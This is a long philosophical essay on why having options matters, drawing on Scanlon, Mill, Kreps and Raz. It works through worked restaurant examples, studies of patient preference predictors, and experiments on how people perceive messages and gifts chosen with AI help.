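# Why having choices matters: instrumental, expressive, symbolic and intrinsic value

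## What is a choice, and in what ways can having one be good?

Moral and political philosophers study why it is good for people to have options, and whether anything about having them is good apart from their results. Welfare economics has a technical branch on the same subject. Few people doubt that someone with more options tends to get better results, but most other claims about the value of choice are disputed. These disputes bear on public policy. In the past few decades, governments in several countries have let families choose schools and patients choose hospitals. Bhattacharya (2020), in *When and why might choice in public services have intrinsic (dis)value?*, reports that supporters have defended these reforms on two quite different grounds: that choice improves the services, and that choice is good whatever its effect on them.

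Suppose two graduates, Ruth and Tomas, both become teachers. Ruth has offers from a school, a law firm, a newspaper, a bank and a laboratory, and after weighing them for a month she takes the school. Tomas lives in a country where a labour office assigns graduates to jobs, and it assigns him to a school much like Ruth's. He would have chosen the school if he had had Ruth's five offers. They earn the same pay, and both like the work and do it well. Nothing about the job separates them, but many people will still feel that Ruth has something Tomas lacks, and it is not obvious what.

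### The choice one makes and the choice one has

The word "choice" has two meanings here. Ruth made a choice when she accepted the school's offer. She also had a choice, and she would have had it even if she had signed the first letter on the pile and thrown the others away. *The Significance of Choice* (Scanlon, 1986), a set of lectures on moral responsibility, starts from this ambiguity. The choice a person makes is an act, while the choice a person has is a situation in which such an act determines what will happen. That situation includes the alternatives, how desirable each of them is, and what the person knows about them.

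The list of jobs is only part of the choice Ruth has. If her five offer letters left out the salaries and gave her an hour to reply, she would have a worse choice, even with the same five jobs. To have a choice, a person must also get to choose from the list. If the labour office had five vacancies that suited Tomas and picked one for him, he did not have a choice of five. Dowding (1992) remarks in *Choice* that we would hardly call a set of options a choice for someone who never gets to choose between them.

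Scanlon is mainly interested in the choices people make, because they affect our moral judgements. Tomas can complain that nobody let him become a lawyer, but Ruth hardly can, even if she comes to envy lawyers. Scanlon explains this sort of difference partly by the choice each person had. People may reasonably demand that their lives depend on their own choices, made under reasonably good conditions. An institution that has met this demand has gone a long way towards justifying itself, even to those who then chose badly. Where the conditions were poor, the fact that someone chose justifies much less. This argument works only if having a choice is worth something to the person who has it, so Scanlon needs an account of what it is worth.

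### Option sets

An option set is the usual way to describe the alternatives in such a situation. It contains the mutually exclusive alternatives open to a person, exactly one of which will come about. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, gives the example of someone who must decide whether to buy insurance and so faces the set {buy insurance, skip insurance}. Someone who has to buy it faces {buy insurance}. This is still an option set, because Gustafsson counts an option as feasible if the person can choose it or if circumstances force it on them, but it offers no choice because it has only one member.

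This is stricter than the everyday use of "options". Ruth's five offers are not yet an option set, because she could also turn them all down, which is a sixth option. If the school would let her write for the newspaper at weekends, doing both jobs is a seventh, separate from doing either job alone, because the options in a set must exclude one another. Tomas has a set with one member only if the posting is binding. If he can refuse it and go without work, his set is {teach, go without work}, which gives him a choice, though a limited one.

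Gustafsson also stipulates that the description of an option leaves out what else the person could have chosen. Otherwise "teaching by choice" and "teaching by posting" would be two different outcomes. Ruth and Tomas would then not have ended up in the same place, and the puzzle about them would disappear just because of how the outcomes were described. The set of options also leaves out any freedom an option might bring later. The bank may give Ruth more options at thirty than the school would, but those options belong to the sets she will face at thirty.

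One person can face several option sets at once, depending on how finely one describes the options. "Teach" might be one option or forty, one for each school with a vacancy. Gustafsson suggests using whichever description yields the most valuable freedom, which is enough for that argument but leaves open how to count options in general. On a legal version of the idea, the set contains what the law permits rather than what the person is able to do. Ruth then loses no options if a recession wipes out four of her offers, since the law still allows her to be a banker.

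### Good as a means, as a part and in itself

Something has instrumental value if it is good as a means to something else, and intrinsic value if its goodness does not derive from anything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with the example of helping people in need. One might say that helping them is good because it meets their needs, and that meeting their needs may be good because it gives them pleasure. This chain of reasons must eventually end in something with intrinsic value, and pleasure is the example philosophers since Plato have given most often.

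Something has constitutive value when it is good as part of something else that is good. For example, a slow movement can be good because it belongs to a good symphony. It is part of the symphony rather than a means to it. People easily mistake constitutive value for intrinsic value because there is no later effect to point to. But the movement's value still depends on the symphony, and on its own it may be rather dull.

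Ruth's offers could have been good in any of these ways. They had instrumental value if they led her to a job that suits her. They had constitutive value if running one's own life is good and having more than one career to choose from is part of running it. They had intrinsic value if having them was good for her even apart from these other benefits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another example that fits the four offers Ruth turned down. Lending one's house to a struggling artist for a year may be good because of the opportunity it provides, even if the artist wastes the year. Nothing came of the law firm's letter either, but one can think it good that Ruth had it without thinking it was good for its own sake.

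Writers on public policy tend to use "intrinsic" more loosely. Bhattacharya quotes Dowding and Peter John's definition, on which choice has instrumental value for what it brings and intrinsic value for what it is. Bhattacharya objects that a choice of doctor may bring a patient both more autonomy and a better doctor, and the definition gives no reason to call one intrinsic and the other instrumental. Bhattacharya prefers to separate the value of choosing from the value of the outcome, and does so with a thought experiment. In one world, every family picks its school. In another, an omniscient planner assigns each child to the school the family would have picked, without asking them. Every child goes to the same school in both, so if the first world is better in any respect, the difference must come from the choosing.

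Ruth and Tomas are that experiment on a small scale. Comparing them isolates everything except the outcome, and this includes several different things. Ruth may have enjoyed her month of deciding, and Tomas may resent the labour office. Ruth may also have found out that she cares less about money than she thought. Dowding thinks choice is worth valuing in itself only in the sense that it helps us discover our own preferences. Bhattacharya would count Ruth's enjoyment as intrinsic value, while granting that philosophers use the term differently. In their usage, the enjoyment is one more good effect, and choosing is a means to it.

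Having the choice can also be bad for Ruth, in ways she would have avoided if the planner had decided for her. Deciding took her a month. She may go on wondering about the law firm, and if the school disappoints her, she has only herself to blame.

Gustafsson sets a harder test. Suppose a large option set offers intrinsically good freedom of choice and a smaller one does not, but the smaller one contains the option the person would have taken anyway. Facing the large set should then be better overall, provided that no other value connected with choice changes the result. Because of this condition, anyone who says on this ground that Ruth is better off than Tomas has to identify something that remains after setting aside the enjoyment, the self-discovery and the resentment.

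### A particular freedom and freedom as such

If Ruth is glad of the newspaper's offer because she likes the idea of journalism, she values a particular freedom, and its worth to her depends on the worth of journalism. She might also be glad to have had a lot of freedom, and not because of any single offer. Carter (2021), in the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, argues that political talk of "more" freedom or "equal" freedom relies on this second attitude. If freedom mattered only because of the particular things people are free to do, there would be no separate reason to care how much of it anyone has. Carter calls the value of freedom as such its non-specific value.

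Valuing freedom as such is different from valuing it for its own sake. Ruth does not know at twenty-two what she will want at forty, so she has reason to want plenty of options then, even though she cannot say which of them she will need. If she wants them for that reason, she values freedom as such, but as a means. Conversely, a particular freedom can be more than a means. The freedom to worship, for example, is arguably part of a religious life and not just a way of getting one.

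The value of a given choice also differs from person to person. Scanlon distinguishes the value a choice has for one individual, which depends on that person's aims and how well he or she is likely to choose, from a "normalized" value, a rough common standard for arguing about rules and institutions. By the common standard, it matters a great deal that people can choose whom they live with, and much less that they can choose what others wear. Scanlon admits that not everyone would agree with that ranking. Even the individual value is what a person ought to put on the choice in advance, given his or her own values and habits, which may differ from what the person says it is. So Tomas may be content with his posting, but that does not show that graduates lose nothing under a system of postings.

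### Four answers

Ruth might have several things that Tomas lacks. One is a better chance of ending up in work that suits her, since she had offers to choose from and knows things about herself that a labour office does not. Another is that her becoming a teacher expresses something about her, such as what she thinks is worth doing, while his posting expresses nothing about him. The difference may instead be one of standing, because other people recognised her as competent to run her own life, and he could take his posting as a judgement that he is not. Or she may be better off simply because she had more freedom, if freedom is good for its own sake.

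The story rules out better outcomes for this pair by stipulating that both like their jobs, but it leaves them possible for graduates in general. A real labour office does not know everything, and will send a fair number of people to the wrong jobs.

The answers from outcomes, expression and standing follow Scanlon's 1986 classification, which calls them the predictive, demonstrative and symbolic value of choice. Scanlon did not claim that the three exclude one another or that they cover everything. They may overlap in the choice of a career, for example. He wants to choose his own career because he wants his life to reflect his own taste and judgement, but he adds that such examples may also involve symbolic value. Freedom for its own sake is not one of his three categories, although he holds that people reasonably attach intrinsic significance to having outcomes depend on their choices.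 Gustafsson lists Isaiah Berlin, Amartya Sen and Carter among those who think freedom of choice is intrinsically valuable. Dowding sees little intrinsic value in increasing choice, and Gustafsson sees none in having it.

Some AI researchers now propose systems that maximize the outcomes a person can reach. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to increase its user's "empowerment", which is roughly how much the user's actions influence what happens later. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) presents an objective that rises with the number of possible goals people can attain. A measure of this kind could track some of the four goods and miss others.

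## When do options lead to better outcomes?

The most obvious reason to want options is that they help people get what they want. Scanlon gives the example of ordering in a restaurant. He wants a meal that suits his tastes, and a good way to get one is to let it depend on what he chooses from the menu. The choice has predictive value because his order is a good guide to what he will enjoy.

The instrumental value of choosing depends on the circumstances. If Scanlon is drunk when he orders at a restaurant, knows little about the cuisine, or wants to impress his companions with how much spice he can take, his order is a poor guide to what he will enjoy. The value also depends on the other ways of deciding what he eats. At an exotic restaurant with sophisticated friends, he may get a better dinner if one of them orders. His wish for a good dinner, usually a reason to choose for himself, is then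 a reason to let a friend choose.

Scanlon uses the same idea to explain when a law may restrict people's choices for their own good. Such a law looks justified when a choice could seriously harm people and the circumstances make them bad at avoiding that harm. Seat belt laws seem to fit, since drivers can die in crashes and few think about crashing when they set off. Scanlon adds two conditions unrelated to prediction. The choice should matter little as a way of expressing oneself, and the mistake should be so common that the law does not single out any group as incompetent.

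John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument that people usually predict best what will be good for them. Mill thought that ordinary people have far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can have. When society overrules people in matters that concern only them, it has to rely on general presumptions. These may be wrong, and even if they are right, outsiders may misapply them to a particular case. Mill's claim is empirical, and it is more plausible for some decisions than for others. For example, a doctor knows better than her patient what a drug will do, even though the patient knows best how much the pain bothers him.

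Mill also argued that people develop judgement only by choosing, just as they develop muscles only by using them. This gives people a reason to choose for themselves even when someone else would choose better today, since practice may help them choose better later. How much they learn depends on what they find out afterwards. Practice helps more with ordering dinner, which people do thousands of times and can soon judge, than with choosing a career, which they do only a few times without ever seeing how the alternatives would have gone.

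### Not knowing what one will want

Options can be especially useful to people who do not yet know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied someone who first picks a set of options and later picks one option from it. On a simpler view, a set is worth exactly as much as the best thing in it, so combining two sets never produces anything better than both. Kreps allowed the combination to be better than either set alone, while still assuming that a set is at least as good as any smaller set it contains. In the form that Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, gives the result, the value of a menu A is a sum over the tastes s that the person may turn out to have:

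V(A) = Σ p(s) × (the highest u(x, s) among the options x in A)

Here p(s) is the probability of taste s, and u(x, s) is how good option x is for someone with that taste. One finds the best option on the menu for each taste and then averages over the tastes.

Suppose Ruth has to book a restaurant today for Friday. One restaurant serves only fish, another serves only liver, and a third serves both. She is equally likely to want fish or liver.

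| Menu | Value if she is in the mood for fish | Value if she is in the mood for liver | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Liver only | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Both | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The third restaurant is worth 3 more than the fish restaurant, even though Ruth will eat only one dish there. The gain comes entirely from her uncertainty. If she knew she would want fish, the option of liver would add nothing. A dish that is not the best for any taste she might have also adds nothing. But someone who had no idea which tastes to expect would value menus by the number of dishes.

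Kreps's assumption that a bigger menu is never worse leaves out people who want to avoid temptation. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the model so that a person can sometimes prefer to commit to a smaller menu. For example, if Ruth is trying to give up puddings, she may prefer a restaurant that has none.

The sums in the table are also correct only if Ruth orders the right dish. Suppose she orders the wrong one with probability e, whatever her mood. A mistake lowers the value of her meal by 8 when she is in the mood for fish and by 6 when she is in the mood for liver, an average of 7. The full menu is then worth 9 − 7e, which is more than the fish restaurant is worth as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time. If she is wrong half the time, the full menu is worth only 5.5, and she should book the fish restaurant.

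Now suppose that Tomas orders for her from the full menu and errs with probability d. She can then expect 9 − 7d, which is better than ordering for herself whenever d is smaller than e. If she errs 30% of the time and he errs 10% of the time, she can expect 6.9 if she orders and 8.3 if he does. The fact that it is her dinner matters to this calculation only because it may help explain why she would know more about what she wants.

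Error rates are enough to answer the question only if both of them make the same kinds of mistakes. If Tomas orders fish every time, he is wrong half the time, like the coin. But all his mistakes are the less harmful kind, so Ruth gets 6 instead of 5.5. This matters more in medicine, where failing to resuscitate someone who wanted it may be much worse than resuscitating someone who didn't, or much less bad, depending on the patient.

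### Predicting what patients want

Some patients cannot choose, for example because they are unconscious or have severe dementia. If they left no instructions, most US states have doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to decide as the patient would have. To test how well surrogates can do this, researchers ask people what treatment they would want in imagined cases, and separately ask their surrogates to guess the answers.

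*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the combined results of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates guessed right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the default next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. Doctors did even worse in several studies. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a similar figure, a median agreement of 71%.

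Shalowitz and colleagues then compared the surrogates with a crude rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and not otherwise. It uses no information about the individual patient's values. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than most, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68%.

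Even husbands, wives and children often guess wrong, which rather supports Mill's view that other people know little about what someone wants. General presumptions did as well as personal acquaintance, but this need not count against Mill, because the surrogates are outsiders too. Surrogates also tend to overestimate what they know. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek et al., 2025) compared the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over with those of their partners. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. Yet 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation, not counting those who said they had no idea.

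Researchers have long hoped that a statistical model could do better. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014, which would use large surveys to work out how wishes vary with characteristics such as age, education and religion. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first such predictor built with machine learning, using data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the survey that Meier and colleagues also used. One version used demographic data, another used data that health records are likely to contain, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted wishes about resuscitation better than the participants' partners did, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%.

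This is less impressive than it sounds, because 63.3% of people in Meier and colleagues' sample wanted resuscitation, so answering "yes" for everybody would have been right about 63% of the time. If the share was similar in the larger sample, the best model added only about seven percentage points. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* provides an even clearer example, using imagined strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates matched the patients' answers 96% of the time. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so the surrogates would have been right more often if they had always chosen it.

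Language models might do better because they can use what a particular person has written or said. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends training such a model on data about the individual patient. Earp and colleagues are still working on a prototype, so most of the evidence comes from related tasks. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could predict treatment choices from a small sample of answers with about 70% accuracy. Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a model personalised with interviews predicted people's preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy, which is close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had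 15 people train an AI agent to speak for them about their future care and found 86.7% agreement with it, though this is a very small group.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that personalised predictors are unnecessary if there is relevant evidence about the individual patient and unhelpful if there is not. But relevant evidence may not make them unnecessary. Surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient had such evidence, yet in the combined studies they guessed no better than those who had not. A model might use that evidence to predict more accurately. The objection seems stronger for patients who left only writing unrelated to treatment, such as posts about football.

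Nobody can fully check such predictions either. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who has lost the capacity to decide cannot confirm them, and one who recovers may answer differently than he or she would have before. They therefore think researchers should compare predictors with surrogates on imagined cases, as the Swiss developers did. Two of those developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the personalised predictor because they thought respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the patient's own reasons, and a correct guess does not guarantee that understanding.

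### If a machine predicts better

None of these studies shows that a machine chooses better than a patient who is able to choose. The researchers score each prediction against what people say they want, so a person's own answer is correct by definition and no machine can beat it. Similarly, a machine that perfectly predicted Ruth's orders would copy her mistakes. If she orders the wrong dish 30% of the time, it would get her the same 6.9 she gets on her own. To do better, it would have to learn how much she enjoyed her dinners, not just what she ordered.

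Suppose someone builds a machine that does this and is wrong only 10% of the time. Ruth no longer has the ordinary predictive reason to order for herself. She may still have a reason to keep the power to overrule the machine, because she sometimes has information it lacks, such as that she had fish for lunch. But this power helps only if she can tell when her choice is better. If she overrules the machine every time its choice differs from hers, she gets the same 6.9 as when she orders for herself.

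Her tastes may also change after the machine has learned them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. Written instructions have the same problem, since they also rely on what the patient wanted earlier. If a patient can still decide, the doctor can ask again.

Mill's argument about practice also still holds, at least in part. If Ruth always lets the machine order, she will not get better at ordering, and she may learn less about what she likes. How serious a loss this is depends on the decision. Being bad at ordering dinner matters little if a reliable machine is always available, but the judgement people develop by running their own lives is harder to replace.

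People can also use a predictor without giving up the decision. Earp and colleagues mention Ballantyne and Style's proposal that the model draft a patient's written instructions, which the patient could correct and approve while still able. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using predictors, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made.

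Shalowitz and colleagues ask which matters more, the decision or who makes it. Predictive value gives a reason to care who decides only to the extent that it affects the outcome. If the machine really chooses better, and Ruth would gain nothing from the practice, anyone who still thinks she should choose must have another reason, such as the value of a choice that expresses something about her.

### Is more choice always better?

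The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), an essay first published in 1982, that an extra option can make people worse off, which never happens in Kreps's model. People can ignore an option they do not want, but choosing takes time and effort, and they have to find out something about an option before they can sensibly ignore it. If Ruth errs 20% of the time, the full menu is worth 7.6 to her, so it is better than the fish restaurant only if the trouble of deciding reduces that value by less than 1.6.

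Dworkin also criticises John Rawls, who argued that people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it would want the most extensive liberty that everyone can have. *Dworkin on choice*, a set of course notes (Green, 2012), explains the disagreement. Rawls thought the extra liberty would do these people no harm because they need not use it. Dworkin replies that everyone else would get the liberty too, and someone who never pollutes a river can still be worse off if other people are free to do so. This seems right, but it is an objection to other people having the option, and does not show that having the option is itself bad for the person who declines it.

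Some philosophers think that expanding choice is an important goal for society only up to a level not far from what well-off citizens of rich liberal countries have today. *Do we have too much choice?*, a recent article in *Economics and Philosophy*, calls this the Sufficiency View and names Joseph Raz among those who hold it or something like it. The article argues instead that expanding choice well beyond this level should remain an important goal, though not one that always outweighs others.

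According to the article, more choice can be worse in particular cases, but these cases are weak evidence about whole lives or societies. A police officer may occasionally wish the rule of law did not apply, even though the country may need more of it. Restricting a harmful option is usually better than reducing choice in general. For example, some people spend their money on cigarettes, but that is not a good reason to cut everyone's income. Restricting cigarettes may even give people more choice over their lifetimes, since tobacco kills up to half of smokers.

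Much the same is true of the effort of deciding. Comparing many careers is hard work, but even if it leads someone to a career only slightly better than the one they would have picked from a shorter list, the benefit adds up over decades. People can also let someone else choose for them. If Ruth may either order for herself or ask Tomas to do it, she has more options than if she has to order for herself, and she can benefit from his better judgement.

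The article argues that more choice would still be valuable by looking back to 1982. Northern Europeans then typically lived shorter lives, GDP per person was 40–45% lower, and society was less tolerant of unusual ways of living. Someone could have said at the time that people had enough choice, and this would now seem wrong. A supporter of the Sufficiency View might reply that people have since gained particular goods, such as longer lives, which the view never opposed. The article's best answer is that nobody knows in advance which new options will turn out to be valuable, which is Kreps's reason for wanting flexibility, applied to a whole society.

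The evidence about happiness is less convincing. The article cites an analysis of 56 countries that found a strong link between happiness and free choice. But the researchers measured how much choice and control people felt they had, and being happy may make people feel more in control. People can also feel in control of their lives without having many options.

Extra options probably become less valuable as people get more of them. Adding liver to the fish menu was worth 3 to Ruth. Suppose the restaurant now adds lamb, which is worth 2 to her when she is in the mood for fish and 9 when she would otherwise want liver. This raises the value of the menu only from 9 to 9.5, and the effort of reading a longer menu could easily outweigh that gain. According to the article, a fiftieth brand of bottled water would likewise add little, while affordable housing would probably add much more, because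 a stable home near good jobs gives people many further options later.

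## How does choosing express the person who chooses?

A choice has demonstrative value when it shows something about the person who makes it. Scanlon, for example, wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although he knows she would be more likely to get something she likes if she chose it. A present he chooses can reflect his feelings about her and his thoughts about the occasion. It can also show that he was willing to spend time on it, remembered what she likes, and was imaginative enough to find something unusual.

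A better predictor does not remove this reason for choosing. Even if a machine could always find the present a man's wife would like most, it would only do what she can already do herself, and he has already decided not to leave the choice to her.

Scanlon wants to choose the furniture and pictures for his own apartment, and to write his own lectures, even though a decorator, an art expert or a talented graduate student might do these things better. He wants the results to come from his own taste and powers of analysis, "for better or worse". If he only wanted visitors to admire his taste, he could secretly hire the decorator and take the credit, but the room would not be his own work. This answers the suspicion that demonstrative value is only a way of telling other people something, as the anniversary example might suggest, or just another instrumental value, with the choice serving as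 a means of pleasing his wife or impressing his guests.

People sometimes prefer that an outcome not reflect them. If a friend and a stranger apply for the same job, Scanlon might prefer that someone else decide between them, even if he is an excellent judge of the candidates and his friend would get the job either way. If he decides, the result will reflect what he thinks of their merits, or how he weighs merit against loyalty.

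### Part author of one's life

Scanlon cares even more about choosing how to live than about choosing furniture. Joseph Raz built a political philosophy around a similar thought in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He describes an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". Such a life differs from others partly in what it might have been and how it came to be what it is. Burra (2016) explains in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* that Raz is mainly interested in autonomy as an achievement, meaning a life that someone has actually shaped. The capacity to shape one's life is valuable only because using it is valuable.

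Raz thinks this capacity has three conditions. A person needs certain mental abilities, such as reasoning, planning and understanding themselves to some degree. They also need an adequate range of options and independence from coercion and manipulation. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, adds that once these conditions hold, it is reasonable to ask people what they have made of their lives.

Two of Raz's examples show how a range of options can be inadequate. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole and will never get out. He has enough food, but he can make only trivial choices, such as whether to eat now or later. The Hounded Woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that is always hunting her. All her choices matter enormously, but she can think about nothing except staying alive. Neither of them is autonomous, because neither has both trivial and important choices to make.

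On this view, choice is a constituent of a good life as well as a means to one. The labour office can give Tomas the career he would have chosen, but it cannot give him a career he chose, and having shaped one's own life consists partly in having made such choices. The options Ruth turned down matter for the same reason. She became a teacher when she could have been a lawyer, and that is a fact about how her life came to be what it is. (Thomas Hurka defends a related ideal of agency, on which rejecting alternatives makes a person responsible for more.)

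In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall considers a person who has few options but gets the life they want, and judges that this life is still deficient because the person has no control over it. Someone happy with an arranged life might deny that it lacks anything. Wall appeals to intuition and openly assumes, rather than argues, that autonomy is part of well-being, so readers who see nothing wrong with Tomas's life are unlikely to change their minds.

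### Why variety and worth matter more than number

If options matter because people use them to shape their lives, their number is a poor measure of their value. With forty offers from almost identical schools, Ruth would have had less say over her life than she had with offers from five different ones. Raz's test is whether a person's options allow activities that together exercise all the capacities humans have an innate drive to use. People want to move around, use their senses and imagination, feel affection and occupy their minds. The man in the pit doesn't have the options to do all this, however many ways he can arrange his meals.

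More options can make a person less autonomous. Wall gives the example of enticing options, which can lure people away from plans they care about, as the Sirens' songs lured sailors. People also have reason to close off some of their own options, for example by marrying.

Wall does not think Raz's test is enough, because it is based on drives that everyone shares. Suppose a man has organised his life around a family farm and the market forces it out of business. He may still have plenty of ways to exercise his body and mind, but he can no longer lead the life he chose. Fifty job offers in the nearest city might not make up for this. Raz recognised the problem and observed that the longer people have been committed to a project, the harder they find it to replace. He also thought that a threat to break a pianist's fingers leaves her without adequate options, even if she could live well enough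 without the piano.

The worth of options matters to Raz because he thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. On his view, the freedom to be cruel to animals adds nothing of value to anyone's autonomy. The chapter *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* argues that this is too strong, and that bad options can matter. Demonstrative value gives one reason to agree. An accountant who never has a chance to steal may be perfectly honest, but the money left in her employer's safe does not reflect her honesty as it would if she had held the key.

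### Choosing without alternatives

It is less clear that expressing oneself requires alternatives. *Our unwillingness to delegate our important choices to others* points out that using one's rational capacities is a mental activity that does not require options that are actually available, so even a slave can do it. Suppose Scanlon spends an afternoon in a shop comparing forty possible presents for his wife and chooses a brass telescope, not knowing that other customers have already reserved the other thirty-nine. The telescope was the only present he could have bought, but it still reflects his memory of what she likes and the time he spent, and it seems to express him just as well as if the others had been for sale.

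Wall thinks that someone in this position, who carefully chooses the best option and then learns that it was the only one, would feel that the choice had lacked something. His reason is that autonomy also depends on what one could have done if one had decided differently. This seems right about control. But the telescope is on the table because Scanlon judged it the best present, and that is enough for the present to express his judgement.

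This kind of luck is unlikely to last, however. Suppose a person makes ten decisions, each between two apparent options of which only one is available, and is equally likely to pick either. The chance of picking the available one every time is 1 in 1,024. Almost anyone would soon decide on something and find it impossible. So a single choice can express a person who has no alternatives, but a whole life can hardly do so unless someone who knows the person extremely well makes the right option available each time. Some philosophers think even this would not matter as long as the person had sourcehood, meaning that they were the genuine source of the action.

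### Choices too small to matter

A choice expresses the person who makes it when something about them explains why they took one option rather than another. The pictures on Scanlon's wall reflect his taste, even though they are not very important. A patient who picks one of two nearly identical antibiotics has not expressed much, because they may simply have named the first drug on the list.

People disagree about which choices are trivial. Scanlon would not mind losing the choice whether to wear a seat belt, and thinks the choice is better when the car buzzes at unbelted drivers. Others regard even the buzzer as a significant loss. Raz thinks an adequate range of options should include small choices, such as when to comb one's hair, as well as large ones, such as a career.

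Small choices may also express more when there is no right answer. If one option is plainly better, taking it shows little beyond good sense. Wall quotes Robert Nozick's suggestion that valuable things often have no single correct ranking, and that people express their individuality in the combination they choose. Nozick was writing about patterns of choices, which can be expressive even if a single choice that reasons don't settle may be no more expressive than a coin toss. If Scanlon chose all his pictures himself, a friend might be able to guess which one he would buy next, whereas pictures bought by coin toss would probably look like a jumble on his walls.

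### Choosing through someone else

When people let someone else carry out a choice, how much the result expresses them depends on what they asked for. If Scanlon tells a shop to send his wife something nice for about $50, the present reflects his budget and his wish to mark the day. If he asks a bookseller to find a first edition of the novel he and his wife read on their honeymoon, the present reflects nearly everything he wanted it to, although the bookseller did the searching.

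A machine that had learned Scanlon's taste could choose exactly the present he would have chosen for his wife. The present would match his taste, and perhaps his memory of what she likes. But it would not show that he had been willing to spend an afternoon looking for it, which was one of the things he wanted it to show. He could recover some of this by going through the machine's suggestions and rejecting the ones that felt wrong.

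Delegation is a bigger problem when it covers a whole life. Wall distinguishes a life that someone autonomously chose from a life in which they keep making their own decisions, and thinks the second is what contributes to well-being. If Ruth freely promised to obey an adviser in everything from now on, she would have chosen her life but would no longer be shaping it. Wall does not rule out all binding commitments, because making them is one way people lead their lives on their own terms. A marriage between equals, for instance, closes off some options but leaves both people plenty to decide.

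### Messages and gifts that come from AI

Several recent experiments have tested how people react when they learn that AI helped to write a personal message. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to imagine getting a text from a friend called John, in which he thanked them, apologised, boasted or blamed them. ChatGPT had generated all the messages, but only half the participants saw a label saying that AI had helped to write them. Participants then rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

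| Message | Average warmth, no label | Average warmth, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's warmth by about 1.3 standard deviations for the apology and 0.9 for the thanks, both large effects. His warmth rose slightly for the boast and the blame, but these changes were not statistically significant, so the label did not make John look worse in every case.

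In a smaller study of 119 people, Khadpe and colleagues tested how much a message revealed about its sender. Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did, and the researchers divided the warm person's rating by the sum of the two. A score of 0.5 means the message does not indicate whether John is warm or cold. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. This fits the idea that people value an apology partly because the words reflect the person apologising. When participants in the larger study explained why John had used AI, they mostly thought he needed help finding the right words, and rarely thought he did not care.

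*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Scott Claessens and colleagues, 2025) reports six preregistered studies with 3,935 British participants. People judged AI users most harshly for personal tasks such as love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and much less harshly for computer code or schedules. Users who gave good reasons and were open about using AI still seemed less caring and less authentic. The researchers think this is partly because using AI takes less effort, which people read as a sign of caring less. Effort is one of the things Scanlon wants his present to show, but it is not the same as choosing, since a husband could spend a week making exactly the present his wife had asked for.

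In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) had people judge messages about a birth or a terminal illness, attributed to a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. People valued a message less when it came from an emotionally distant source, so some of their reaction to ChatGPT was not specific to machines. Still, attributing a message to ChatGPT caused the largest drops in perceived authenticity and moral respect.

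Some of the reaction also seems to be specific to AI. *Gift Giving with AI Assistant* (Ioku and Watamura, 2026), an experiment with 567 people, found that recipients were less grateful for a gift when they knew that AI, rather than a person, had recommended it, whether the giver was a close friend or a casual acquaintance. The giver had followed a suggestion in both cases, so the difference is hard to explain by saying that recipients wanted the gift to be the giver's own idea. Recipients may just dislike AI, or they may think that asking a person takes more trouble. The givers' behaviour fits Scanlon's account better, since they were more willing to use AI recommendations for an acquaintance than for a close friend.

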